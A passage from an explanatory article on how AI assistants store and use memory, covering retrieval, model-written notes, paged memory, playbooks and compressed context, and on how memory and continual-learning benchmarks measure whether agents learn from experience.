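| Semantic memory | Facts, apart from when one learned them | The weights, and notes that state facts | "Ana is allergic to walnuts" |
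| Procedural memory | How to do things | The weights, and saved instructions or feedback | "Check guests' allergies before suggesting a recipe" |

Papers use the borrowed terms differently. *AgentMemBench* (2026) uses "episodic" for records of past experiences and "semantic" for facts distilled from them, as in the table. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses "episodic" for everything that depends on a particular user, which would also include the note about Ana.

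In people, a memory can pass from one store to another. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can store an event after one exposure, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns much more slowly. The hippocampus replays the event to the cortex, mixed with other experiences, so the cortex can learn from it without losing what it has already learned. Machine learning researchers took the idea of replay partly from this theory.

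An assistant with a notes file also has a fast store and a slow one, but usually nothing passes from the notes to the weights. The brain's memory systems are not so sharply separated. Lampinen points out that episodic memory can work over less than a minute or over much longer periods, so it overlaps in range with other kinds of memory. Text also has some advantages over memories in the hippocampus, because a user can read, correct or delete a note, or copy it to a different model.

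### How a model reads its context

A saved fact usually has to be in the context before it can affect the answer. The model then uses attention to combine information from different parts of the context. For each token, it calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, give the standard formula, which amounts to

output = Σ aⱼ × vⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(q · kₜ / √d).

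Both sums run over all the tokens so far.

- q is the query of the current token, which represents the kind of information that would be useful at this point.
- kⱼ is the key of token j, which represents the kind of information that token offers.
- vⱼ is the value of token j, the information it passes on.
- d is the number of entries in each query and key. Dividing by √d stops the products from growing with the length of the lists.
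- aⱼ is the share of attention that token j receives. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose the context holds three remarks, each counted as one token with a single number as its value. The user asks what Ana can eat, and d is 4, so √d is 2. The table leaves out the question to keep the sum short.

| Remark | q · k | Divided by √d | exp | Share | Value | Share × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is allergic to nuts | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 84% | 10 | 8.44 |
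| Ana lives in Leeds | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 11% | 2 | 0.23 |
| The oven is new | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 23.80 | | | 8.67 |

The output, 8.67, comes almost entirely from the allergy. A real model does this calculation many times in every layer. A partial cue can be enough because the query doesn't have to match a key exactly.

However, irrelevant text can reduce the allergy's share. If the context held another 100 remarks that each scored 0, the exponentials would add up to 123.80 and the allergy's share would fall to 16%. The model can prevent this only by giving the allergy a much higher score. If the allergy scored 10 after the division instead of 3, its share would be 99.5% even with the extra remarks.

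Long contexts also require a lot of computation and memory. The model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. To avoid recalculating each token's keys and values, the model stores them in a KV cache, which grows in proportion to the text. According to Eyuboglu and colleagues, the open model Llama 70B needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens. They also found that increasing the context from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens reduced the amount of text the smaller Llama 8B could produce per second on one chip by a factor of 77.

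*AgentMemBench* adds that models retrieve information less accurately when it is in the middle of the context. The models it discusses date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. But anyone who wants an assistant to draw on years of conversation still has to choose which parts the model will read.

### Finding the fact by similarity

The simplest way to choose is to save every conversation and search for the passages most similar to the question. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, built a plain system of this kind:

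1. It cuts the history into overlapping passages of 256 tokens, with dates.
2. A small model turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system does the same with the question and finds the 128 passages whose lists point in the most similar direction.
4. A second model reads each of these passages together with the question and picks the best 15.
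5. The main model receives those 15 passages and answers.

The fact about Ana can get lost at almost every step. The cut between two passages may separate "she's allergic to nuts" from the sentence that names Ana, although the overlap makes this less likely. Indirect cues are most likely to fail at step 3, which measures similarity as a · b / (|a| × |b|), the cosine of the angle between the two lists. If the lists had only two entries, with the June question at (1, 2), an old chat about bread at (2, 3) and the allergy at (3, 0), the bread chat would score 0.99 and the allergy only 0.45. A user who bakes often could have 128 passages that score higher than the allergy. The search may also retrieve the March remark but miss the correction from May.

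The number of passages also affects the system's score. On MemoryAgentBench, a collection of memory tasks, it scored 48.3% with 15 passages, 11.7 points lower with one, and 14.6 points lower with 120.

Some questions depend on a change that resembles the question even less. Suppose the user said in April that they would make an almond tart for the dinner if Ana could eat almonds by then, and otherwise a lemon cake. The May remark about walnuts doesn't mention a tart or a cake, but it determines the answer. The MEME benchmark calls this a cascade. Bao and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the benchmark's questions in three ways, giving it the whole history, the passages their system retrieved, or only the necessary evidence in date order.

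| What the question tests | Whole history | Retrieved passages | Only the evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Deletion | 63% | 29% | 86% |
| Cascade | 48% | 4% | 82% |
| Invalidation | 24% | 18% | 92% |

The last column shows that this model can usually work out what has changed if it has the right evidence. Retrieval by similarity works perfectly for exact recall but almost never for cascades. The whole history also contains all the evidence, so the irrelevant material must account for much of the gap between the first column and the last.

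### Notes that the model writes

An assistant can instead select what to save during a conversation. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that lets a model create, read, update and delete files that persist between conversations. In March, the model might write "Ana: nut allergy" in one of these files. The note is short enough for the harness to load in every conversation, so the model can use it in June even if the question doesn't resemble it.

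But the model has to judge in March what will matter in June. It may not write the note, or it may write that the user has the allergy. In May, it must find the old note and change it. If it adds a second note instead, the two will conflict. *HaluMem* tested each stage separately on several commercial and open memory systems. The systems captured less than 60% of the facts they should have stored, made less than half of the updates correctly and answered less than 56% of the questions correctly. Errors at the early stages carried over to the later ones.

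Bao and colleagues examined 33,902 decisions that Mem0, a popular memory system, made about what to write. Only 4.4% were updates or deletions, and many of those were duplicates or badly formed, so 1.9% of all decisions changed or removed anything. When the researchers blocked all updates and deletions, the system's accuracy on LoCoMo, a test of recall from long conversations, rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. The model apparently coped better with outdated notes than with Mem0's attempts to correct them.

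Rewriting can also destroy useful detail. When Bao and colleagues made their system extract separate facts from the history and search those instead of the history itself, its score on MemoryAgentBench fell from 48.3% to 28.7%. The largest drop was on tasks that require learning from examples in the history, probably because an example is of little use once the system has split it into separate facts.

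The plain retrieval system beat the dedicated memory systems in six of seven comparisons, although on one test its lead was only 0.13 points. It was also much faster, taking 306 seconds to store and search ten MEME histories, compared with 9,301 seconds for the slowest of the others. But keeping everything makes it harder to discard information, and the plain system scored 29% on MEME's deletion questions, against 48% for another system, MemMachine.

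### Paged memory

A third approach keeps the full record but lets the model move text in and out of its context. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) bases this on the way an operating system moves data between a computer's fast memory and its disk. When the context is about 70% full, MemGPT warns the model, which can then save anything important, either to a notes area that stays in the context or to outside storage. When the context is full, the system replaces a large block of messages with a summary and keeps the originals in a database that the model can search.

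If the model doesn't act on the warning about space, the March remark stays in the context only as part of a summary. The next time the context fills up, the system summarises that summary along with newer messages. If each round kept 90% of the details, only about 35% would be left after ten rounds. The original is still in the database, but the model has to start a search to retrieve it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory blindness" for the resulting failure, in which an agent has no indication that the fact it needs is in storage. The opposite mistake is to fill the context with records that don't help.

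In Packer and colleagues' main test, each question referred back to one of five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of the questions correctly from a summary of the sessions, and 92.5% when it could search the full record with MemGPT. These questions pointed clearly to the earlier conversation, which made the need to search much more obvious than it is in the cake question. MemGPT has since become a platform called Letta, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).

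### Playbooks

The assistant could also learn a procedure from the episode, such as checking every guest's allergies before it suggests a recipe. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) collect such lessons in a "playbook" that the model reads before each task. They warn against letting a model rewrite all its notes at once. In one run of an earlier method, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes.

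Their method, ACE, therefore changes one entry at a time. A "generator" attempts the task and marks which entries helped or misled it. A "reflector" draws lessons from what went right and wrong. A "curator" turns these into short new entries, and ordinary software merges them into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has counts of how often it has helped and done harm. The same model plays all three roles, with its weights fixed.

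On AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated email and other apps, the average score of DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 42.4% to 59.5% as it added to the playbook during the test. It didn't need the correct answers, because it could observe whether its code had worked. When it labelled items in financial documents, it had no such signal, and its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. A playbook can also preserve wrong lessons. If the assistant concluded from a guest's polite refusal that Ana disliked cake, it would act on that mistake every time it read the entry.

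A new entry can also disrupt something that used to work, even though the weights haven't changed. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, call this harness-level forgetting. To limit it, they test every proposed change to the notes, skills or instructions on a sample of past cases, and reject it if too many of those cases now fail. On six kinds of household task in a simulated, text-based world, the agent succeeded 47.1% of the time without learning. With learning and no limit on failures, it reached 63.0%, but its success on earlier tasks ended up an average of 10.9 points below its best. When they rejected any change that caused a new failure on a past case, that loss shrank to 2.6 points but overall success also fell slightly, to 61.7%, so the trade-off between stability and plasticity applies to notes as well as weights.

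### Compressed context

A user's whole history may be useful to keep in the context but take too much compute to process there. Eyuboglu and colleagues compress a long text into a much smaller KV cache, which they call a cartridge. Training adjusts only the keys and values in the cartridge and leaves the model's weights fixed.

Training the cartridge only to predict the text let the model recite it almost perfectly, but not answer varied questions about it. Models have similar trouble with facts they learn through fine-tuning. The researchers instead had the model ask and answer its own questions about parts of the text. They then trained the cartridge so that the model's answers with it matched those the model gave with the relevant part in its context, much as in self-distillation. Across several tests, cartridges worked as well as the full text with 38.6 times less memory. They also let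 a model with a 128,000-token context window use a 484,000-token textbook, and the model could combine two cartridges trained separately.

Making one cartridge for a model with 8 billion weights took about 30 minutes on eight high-end chips. That may be worthwhile for a law firm that asks thousands of questions about the same contracts, but less so for a conversation that changes every day. A cartridge made in April would not include the May correction. The user also could not open it and edit the word "nuts", because a cartridge is a table of numbers.

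### What memory tests measure

LoCoMo is one of the most widely used tests of whether a system can recall facts after a long conversation. Maharana, Lee and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024). They had language models play two characters who chat over as many as 32 sessions, and people then corrected the conversations. These average 16,000 tokens, which was long in 2024. Models at the time did much worse than people, especially on questions about when things happened.

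The table shows recent scores. The middle column gives scores for the best memory system in Bao and colleagues' comparison, and the last column gives those the company Mem0 published for its own product in *AI memory benchmarks in 2026* (2026).

| Test | Best in comparison | Mem0's own figures |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| LongMemEval | 87.5% | 94.4% |
| MEME | 44.7% | not given |
| MemoryAgentBench | 53.4% | not given |
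| BEAM, about 1 million tokens | not tested | 64.1% |
| BEAM, about 10 million tokens | not tested | 48.6% |

The LoCoMo scores are as high as they can usefully get. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) found errors in 99 of the 1,540 answers in the key, so a system with perfect memory should score only about 93.6%. In one case, the key includes a model of Ferrari that appears nowhere in the conversation. The audit also gave deliberately wrong answers to the language model that usually does the marking. The model caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of vague answers on the right topic. LongMemEval is limited by its length, since the standard version uses about 115,000 tokens per question, which fits in the context window of most current models.

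Scores from different sources are hard to compare. In Bao and colleagues' table, Mem0 scores 64.2% on LoCoMo, far below the company's own figure. Differences in the version of Mem0, the answering model and the marking method could all contribute to the gap. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), the same answers scored 27.5 points higher when a language model judged them than when a program counted the words they shared with the answer key.

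Even a perfect recall score would be weak evidence of flexible memory. The question "What is Ana allergic to?" specifies both the person and the fact to retrieve, so an assistant could answer it correctly and still suggest a walnut cake on Saturday. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) added questions that test for this kind of failure. In one example, a user says they are preparing for an important exam and want to avoid distractions, and much later asks whether to start a new television series. Li and colleagues removed pairs in which the question closely resembled the earlier remark, and marked an answer as correct if it was consistent with that remark.

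| System | Recalling facts | Acting on an earlier remark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the whole conversation | 71.8% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o with the whole conversation | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o with A-Mem, a memory system | 59.6% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o with the best of three retrieval methods | 45.3% | 15.6% |

The models in the first two rows had the remark in their context, so failures of storage or search can't explain their low scores. They didn't connect the remark with the question, much as other models failed to connect a car wash with the need for a car. These are older models, and stronger ones may well do better. Some of the marking is also debatable, since a friend who knew about the exam might still recommend the series.

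A system can also behave well by luck. Most cakes contain no walnuts, so one safe suggestion is weak evidence that the system remembered to avoid them. A convincing test needs many cases in which a system without the memory would usually go wrong.

MemoryBench tests whether systems improve from feedback. Ai and colleagues had a language model, acting as a user, comment on a system's answers to one set of tasks, then tested the system on new tasks of the same kinds. The 11 datasets included legal, academic and writing tasks. None of the three dedicated memory systems consistently did better than plain retrieval over the old conversations. On tasks with short questions and long answers, the model did best with no memory. Ai and colleagues think the memory systems store comments such as "this is too long" as facts rather than as lessons about how to do the task. Their main results come from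 a model with only 8 billion weights, which may have been too weak to make good use of the feedback. *MemoryArena* (2026), where later tasks depend on what an agent learned in earlier sessions, also reports low success rates for leading memory methods.

### Whether the weights must change

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think that AI systems should never stop learning. They founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they base this view on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever a system has learned is therefore only an approximation, which the system must keep updating. Sutton objects to the term "continual learning",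 since "all learning is continual".

The hypothesis is hard to dispute. No training set could have included Ana's allergy, let alone the correction in May. But it implies only that some part of the system must keep changing, and that part can be a notes file. To argue for changing the weights, one must also assume that text in the context cannot hold everything worth learning. This is plausible for skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising from a patient's breathing that something is wrong. It is also plausible for lessons spread over thousands of cases, because a model cannot fit an unlimited number of notes or documents into its context, as Lampinen observes.

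Zhang and colleagues argue for storing new information in the context because it is generally cheaper to change than the weights, and people can read it and remove entries that are private or out of date. Long playbooks need not be very expensive either. In one test with GPT-5.1, the system could reuse earlier calculations for 92% of its input, which cut the cost of that input by 83%. A developer could retrain the model from time to time on whatever had proved useful to many users. Until the next retraining, the notes would have to cover everything new, so this approach depends on how well the system finds and applies them. The results on cascades and unstated constraints are not encouraging on that point.

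Changing the weights can cause catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which resets little-used units. But the photograph experiments with that method tested only whether a network could keep learning, not whether it remembered earlier tasks.

Lampinen thinks either side could be right, and that some goals may not require continual learning. A model can prove a theorem without remembering it the next day, but a household assistant that forgot Ana's allergy after every conversation would be of little use.

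## Measuring whether AI agents learn from experience

An assistant that completes 90 of 100 office tasks may have learned a lot from the first few, or it may have been able to do them all along, and its total score would be the same either way. A score that rises over time is better evidence of learning, but it may rise only because the later tasks are easier or because the agent has had more chances to get lucky. Most tests cannot detect learning at all because, as Asawa (2026) points out in the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, testers usually discard a model's experience after each task and then add up the separate scores.

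The gain measures learning more directly, by comparing a system's scores on the same tasks with and without its earlier experience. An agent can improve within one long task, by using in the tenth hour what it found out in the first, or across tasks, by using lessons from one job to do the next one better. It may improve in only one of these ways. For example, a consultant might master each client's business within a week but never get quicker at learning a new one.

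### The database that changes halfway

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures improvement across tasks. The benchmark, released in June 2026, has 301 problems in six series, in areas such as fixing software, forecasting sales and playing poker. Each series has a hidden pattern that a model could not know from its training but can discover as it works.

In the database series, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews, such as how many verified purchases the electronics section contains. Nobody tells it how the database is organised. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer earns

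reward = 1 − (queries used / 15).

A wrong answer earns nothing.

The researchers deliberately made the database awkward. The electronics reviews are in a table called "g2_reviews", whose "vrf" column records whether a purchase was verified. Electronics prices are in whole cents, while the prices of office products and musical instruments are in dollars. An agent that remembers where to find verified purchases can answer the question with one query and earn 0.93, while one that has to work this out again might need three queries and earn 0.80.

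After question 20, a migration makes some of this knowledge false. Updated electronics prices appear in a new column, but the old column remains, so a remembered query still runs and returns a plausible, outdated price. One table of musical instrument data gets a new name and loses some of its rows, and another table replaces it. Other lessons remain true, such as where to find the electronics reviews, so the agent has to discard only what is outdated.

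### Normalised gain

The six series use different scales, and a system that already does well has less room to improve. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (r_exp − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh).

- r_exp is the system's average reward when it keeps its experience.
- r_fresh is its average reward when it starts fresh on every problem.
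- r_max is the highest average reward anyone could expect.

Suppose a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1. Its normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, so experience closed a quarter of the gap between its starting score and the maximum. A rise from 0.80 to 0.95 is also 0.15, but it closes three-quarters of the gap. If experience makes a system worse, its gain is negative.

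A large gain can also reflect a poor start. A system that rises from 0.10 to 0.55 has a normalised gain of 0.50, twice that of the system that started at 0.40, although both finish at 0.55. The benchmark therefore also ranks systems by the reward they earn.

The table shows some of the results, with 95% error ranges. "Full history" means that the model's context contains the whole record, or as much of it as fits.

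| Memory | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, a harness for programming | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.60 |
| Notes written by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
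| ACE, which keeps a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notes written by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems, but their results only partly support this. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and the full history did equally well at the same cost, and the error ranges of the top systems overlap. The evidence against ACE is stronger, since it gained less than half as much as the full history with the same model and cost more than three times as much.

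Results also differ widely between the series behind these averages. In one, an agent receives 90 scans of a radio band and has to report every channel in use, including those that happen to be silent. Remembering earlier scans helps, and GPT-5.4 with its full history raised its average score from 0.22 to 0.51. In the database series, Claude Code rose from 0.21 to 0.55, a normalised gain of 43.6%.

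In poker, by contrast, five of the 12 systems did worse on average with experience than without it, even though the opponents in this series follow fixed strategies with weaknesses that a player could learn to exploit. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (a standard betting unit) over 120 hands when it started each hand fresh, but only 115 when it kept notes. Its weights were the same in both cases, so the notes must have led it to play worse.

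### Keeping old lessons and learning new ones

The benchmark also splits the gain into stability and plasticity. Each series has stages, with a change in the data or the opponent between them. The first problem of a stage shows how well a system applies what it already knows to changed conditions, because it has had no feedback there yet. The later problems show how quickly it adapts. If f is the share of problems that open a stage, then

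stability = f × (gain on opening problems) / (r_max − r_fresh),

plasticity = (1 − f) × (gain on other problems) / (r_max − r_fresh),

and the two add up to the normalised gain.

Suppose the system that goes from 0.40 to 0.55 faces ten problems, two of which open a stage. If it scores 0.43 on those two and 0.58 on the rest, its stability is 0.2 × 0.03 / 0.60 = 0.01 and its plasticity is 0.8 × 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.24, so nearly all its learning happened within stages. The stability figure is based on much less data than the plasticity figure because few problems open a stage.

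ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability. They improved with repeated exposure to the same conditions but lost the benefit when conditions changed. Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information.

According to its records, one agent in the sales series decided that it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast about 228 a year for the next five years. When its score fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936, it switched to a forecast that grew from 321 to 580. It had seen years of sales data by then, but it reacted mainly to the latest result.

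Another agent had to estimate survival rates for 36 groups of patients from a series of medical studies that each measured different things. By the 15th study, its notes contained evidence on groups that this study did not cover. It dismissed 28 of the groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave the same estimate for all of them, and its reward was close to zero. Like the models that failed to connect an exam with a television series, it did not use information it already had.

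### Limits and later results

Each series has between 12 and 120 problems, far fewer than an assistant would meet in a year at work. All 12 systems keep their experience in the context or in files, so the results don't cover methods that update the weights. The researchers did not test every model with every kind of memory, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the model from that of the memory. It is also unclear what score a competent person would get, though work on human baselines is under way for some of the series, according to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page.

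In late November 2026, that page still listed the same 12 systems, with slightly different figures. Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6 with its full history both scored 24.1%, Mem0 had risen to 22.4% and ACE had fallen to 7.7%.

*Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) reports gains for several existing memory methods with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, including 10.3% for Mem0 and 4.2% for ACE. Mem0's gain came almost entirely from two series, fixing software (40.8%) and forecasting sales (28.4%), while its gains on the other four were zero or slightly negative. One of those four was the database series, where Mem0 had helped GPT-5.4 a great deal, so a memory system that works well with one model may do little for another.

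One possible improvement is to check lessons before storing them. A record of a task shows what happened, but not whether the lesson the agent drew from it is correct, applies more widely or is still up to date. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) gives the software that writes the memories read-only access to the environment, so that it can test a lesson first. In the database series, a check could reveal that a price column had stopped matching the current prices. The method raised rewards and lowered costs with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

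### One task for twelve hours

*EdgeBench* (2026) measures how much AI agents improve while working on a task. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company behind TikTok, assembled its 134 tasks, which take human experts an average of 57 hours and include scientific analysis, large software projects and machine-checked proofs. An agent has at least 12 hours for each task. It can run its own checks without limit, and it can submit work to a separate judge, which applies hidden tests and returns a score or comments.

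The researchers recorded about 38,000 hours of work. For each of five models, they took the best score so far on every task and averaged these scores. The average followed an S-shaped curve when they plotted it against the logarithm of time:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

- S(t) is the average score after t hours.
- S_max is the level at which the curve flattens out.
- t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of S_max.
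- β sets how steep the curve is in the middle.

For example, if S_max is 60, t_mid is two hours and β is 1, the score is 20 after one hour, 30 after two, 40 after four and 51 after 12, so it improves more in the first two hours than in the next ten.

The curve accounts for about 99.8% of the variation in the averages. When the researchers fitted it to the first 6.5 hours alone, it predicted the remaining hours with a typical error of less than one point.

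They treat a task as a network of small parts, each worth some points, in which finishing one part makes neighbouring parts easier. If x is the share finished, progress is proportional to x × (1 − x). This is 0.09 when a tenth is finished, 0.25 at halfway and 0.09 again when a tenth is left. Progress is slower at the start because the agent has little to build on, and at the end because little remains to gain. The researchers also assume that the amount of searching needed grows exponentially with a part's difficulty, so progress depends on the logarithm of time. Together, these assumptions produce the formula.

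The explanation is plausible, but the close fit is weak evidence for it. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39. The smoothness comes from averaging many tasks, since progress on a single task is usually uneven. On one task, an agent using GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Together, those 27 raised it from 42.8 to 67.0.

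### Learning or just trying again

A best-so-far score can also rise through repeated attempts alone, without any learning. One roll of a fair die averages 3.5, but the best of six rolls averages about 5.6. *EdgeBench* therefore tested Claude Opus 4.8 in two ways on 17 tasks. In one, the agent worked continuously for 12 hours. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, with nothing carried over between them, and received the best of the six scores. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, and the best-of-six scores averaged 36.1.

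This is good evidence that the agent benefited from more than repeated luck, at least for one model on these tasks. It is less clear that all 6.9 points came from learning, because the continuous agent also kept its unfinished work and could have completed some of it later without having learned anything. An experiment that kept the files but deleted the record of what had been tried, or the reverse, would help to separate these effects.

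The researchers did vary how much of the record Opus 4.8 could keep in its context. On 42 tasks, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a million-token context window than with a 200,000-token one, and 4.4 points higher after 12 hours. The agent had the same access to its files in both cases, so saved files did not fully replace a longer context. This agrees with the results on ARC-AGI-3, where models did much better when they could keep their earlier reasoning.

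### Whether learning speed doubles every three months

*EdgeBench* also claims that the speed at which agents learn doubles about every three months. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which different models had similar first-attempt scores, averaging about 7 out of 100. They measured how much each model improved in two hours, then fitted a trend to the two best models at each release date.

The two-hour improvement grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), which is a doubling about every 74 days. The trend fitted to all the leading models is slower, with a doubling about every three months.

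A larger share of newer models' submissions beat their previous best, so submitting more often does not alone explain their improvement. But the measure combines learning with other abilities. Two models with similar first attempts may have started with different knowledge, just as two students may both score 7% on their first attempt at an unfamiliar exam, but the one who knows more mathematics will improve faster once both understand the format. A model that writes and runs code faster will also get further in two hours. The 17-task comparison with fresh starts could separate some of these causes, but the researchers ran it on only one model.

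The trend also cannot continue for long on this scale, because the maximum score is 100. A model that gains 30 points in two hours could double that gain only once. The claim is best read as describing a rapid increase, over about seven months, in how quickly agents make progress on 18 difficult tasks.

### Quicker starts, similar finishes

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience speeds up machine learning research. Five agents worked through series of three to five related tasks, such as forecasting electricity use at different sites, with 30 minutes per task. In one condition, an agent kept its conversation and files from task to task. In the other, it started each task in a new session with a clean workspace.

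The researchers compared final scores and time-weighted scores. The time-weighted score is the average, over the 30 minutes, of the best score so far. Suppose one agent jumps from 0 to 80 points after six minutes and another does so after 15, and neither improves further. Their time-weighted scores are 80 × 24/30 = 64 and 80 × 15/30 = 40, although their final scores are the same.

The table shows how many points each agent gained by keeping its experience.

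| Agent's model | Time-weighted score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience made all five agents quicker, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better results. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with experience led those without by an average of 24 points, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Most of the benefit came from producing a first working solution sooner, or a better one, rather than from improving it more effectively afterwards. Most of the comparisons rest on a single run, so the small differences in final scores may be due to chance.

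To test whether the content of the lessons mattered, Qin and colleagues kept only the short cards on which agents had summarised earlier experiments. They gave some agents cards from related forecasting tasks and others cards from an unrelated series. For three of the four models, the relevant cards led to better first solutions, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but lower time-weighted scores. Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. In one case, very specific cards led it to stick with a weaker type of forecasting model, so a relevant lesson can narrow the search too much.

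### Being taught and finding out

Agents seem to learn much more easily from a method they are given than from their own experience. In *AHABENCH*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught seven models a type of calculation using one example, then gave them a new case of the same type. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new cases after seeing the example's answer with an explanation and working code, but only 6% after seeing the answer alone. The gap was between 32 and 90 percentage points for every model. Part of the gap reflects only the ability to rerun a program with different numbers, which requires little understanding of the method.

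Another part of the benchmark requires agents to work out their own method. An agent reads a mysterious story and can ask up to 20 questions to discover what really happened. Before the final story, it has seen the solutions to six others, which may teach it to ask better questions, such as whether an object is what it appears to be. Cheng and colleagues compare its scores on the final story with and without the earlier six. Qwen 3.6 Plus rose from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100 with the earlier stories. The other four models changed by between −3.8 and +5.9 points, which could be due to chance.

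Agents did far better when they also had hints for the current story. With hints, Qwen averaged 50 points more than with neither hints nor experience, but lost most of that advantage once the hints stopped. A test that gave hints throughout would have made Qwen look like a much better learner than it was.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) found a similar difference in an agent built on the model Mistral Large. Without memory, the agent succeeded on 6.4% of its attempts. A memory of its own experience added 3.9 percentage points, while instruction added 10.6. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, it solved 22 after instruction and 5 after experience. An employer would therefore probably get more from writing down a procedure for an agent than from waiting for it to discover one.

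A final score can also misrepresent how an agent developed. Cheng and colleagues had agents run a simulated vending business for a year. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ended one version of the test with a profit of $495, but its running total averaged a loss of $10 over the year because it recovered late, after months of losses.

### A workplace exam without a fresh start

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has the most realistic tasks of this group but provides the least direct evidence of learning. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. In one task, an agent reviews the design of a computer chip, diagnoses a bug, adapts a fix, checks its security and writes a notice for customers. An agent has to pass each level to reach the next, and to pass, its work must meet every item on a checklist. The checklists average 27 items.

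The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of levels with one attempt at each. With feedback and a second attempt, it passed 47.7% of levels and completed 23.3% of tasks. The paper does not compare these results with those of agents that started each task fresh, though it acknowledges that this comparison would be necessary to assess the knowledge that agents carry from one task to another.

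The scoring counts every level an agent never reached as a failure, so the low totals do not show that the agents failed to learn. An agent that learned nothing but passed 80% of the levels it reached would get credit for 54% of all levels and finish 33% of tasks. In the run with feedback, Opus 5 passed the first level in 86% of tasks. It passed the second, third, fourth and fifth levels in 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the tasks in which it reached them. These rates are hard to interpret. Later levels have longer checklists, which would hide learning, but the tasks in which an agent reaches those levels may be easier, which would look like learning.

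The harness does affect exam scores. All six models that the researchers tried in both harnesses scored higher with Hermes-Agent than with OpenClaw, by an average of 11.4 percentage points when they received feedback. This advantage could come from better memory, but also from better tools or instructions.

### Where the tests agree and conflict

| Test | Comparison without experience | Effect of experience |
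|---|---|---|
| Asawa and colleagues | Same problems, fresh start on each | Best system closed 25.4% of the gap to the maximum |
| *EdgeBench* | Six two-hour attempts instead of one long run | +6.9 points |
| Qin and colleagues | Same tasks in new sessions | −0.9 to +7.6 points on final score |
| Cheng and colleagues, stories | Same story without the earlier six | −3.8 to +12.6 points |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | None | Not known |

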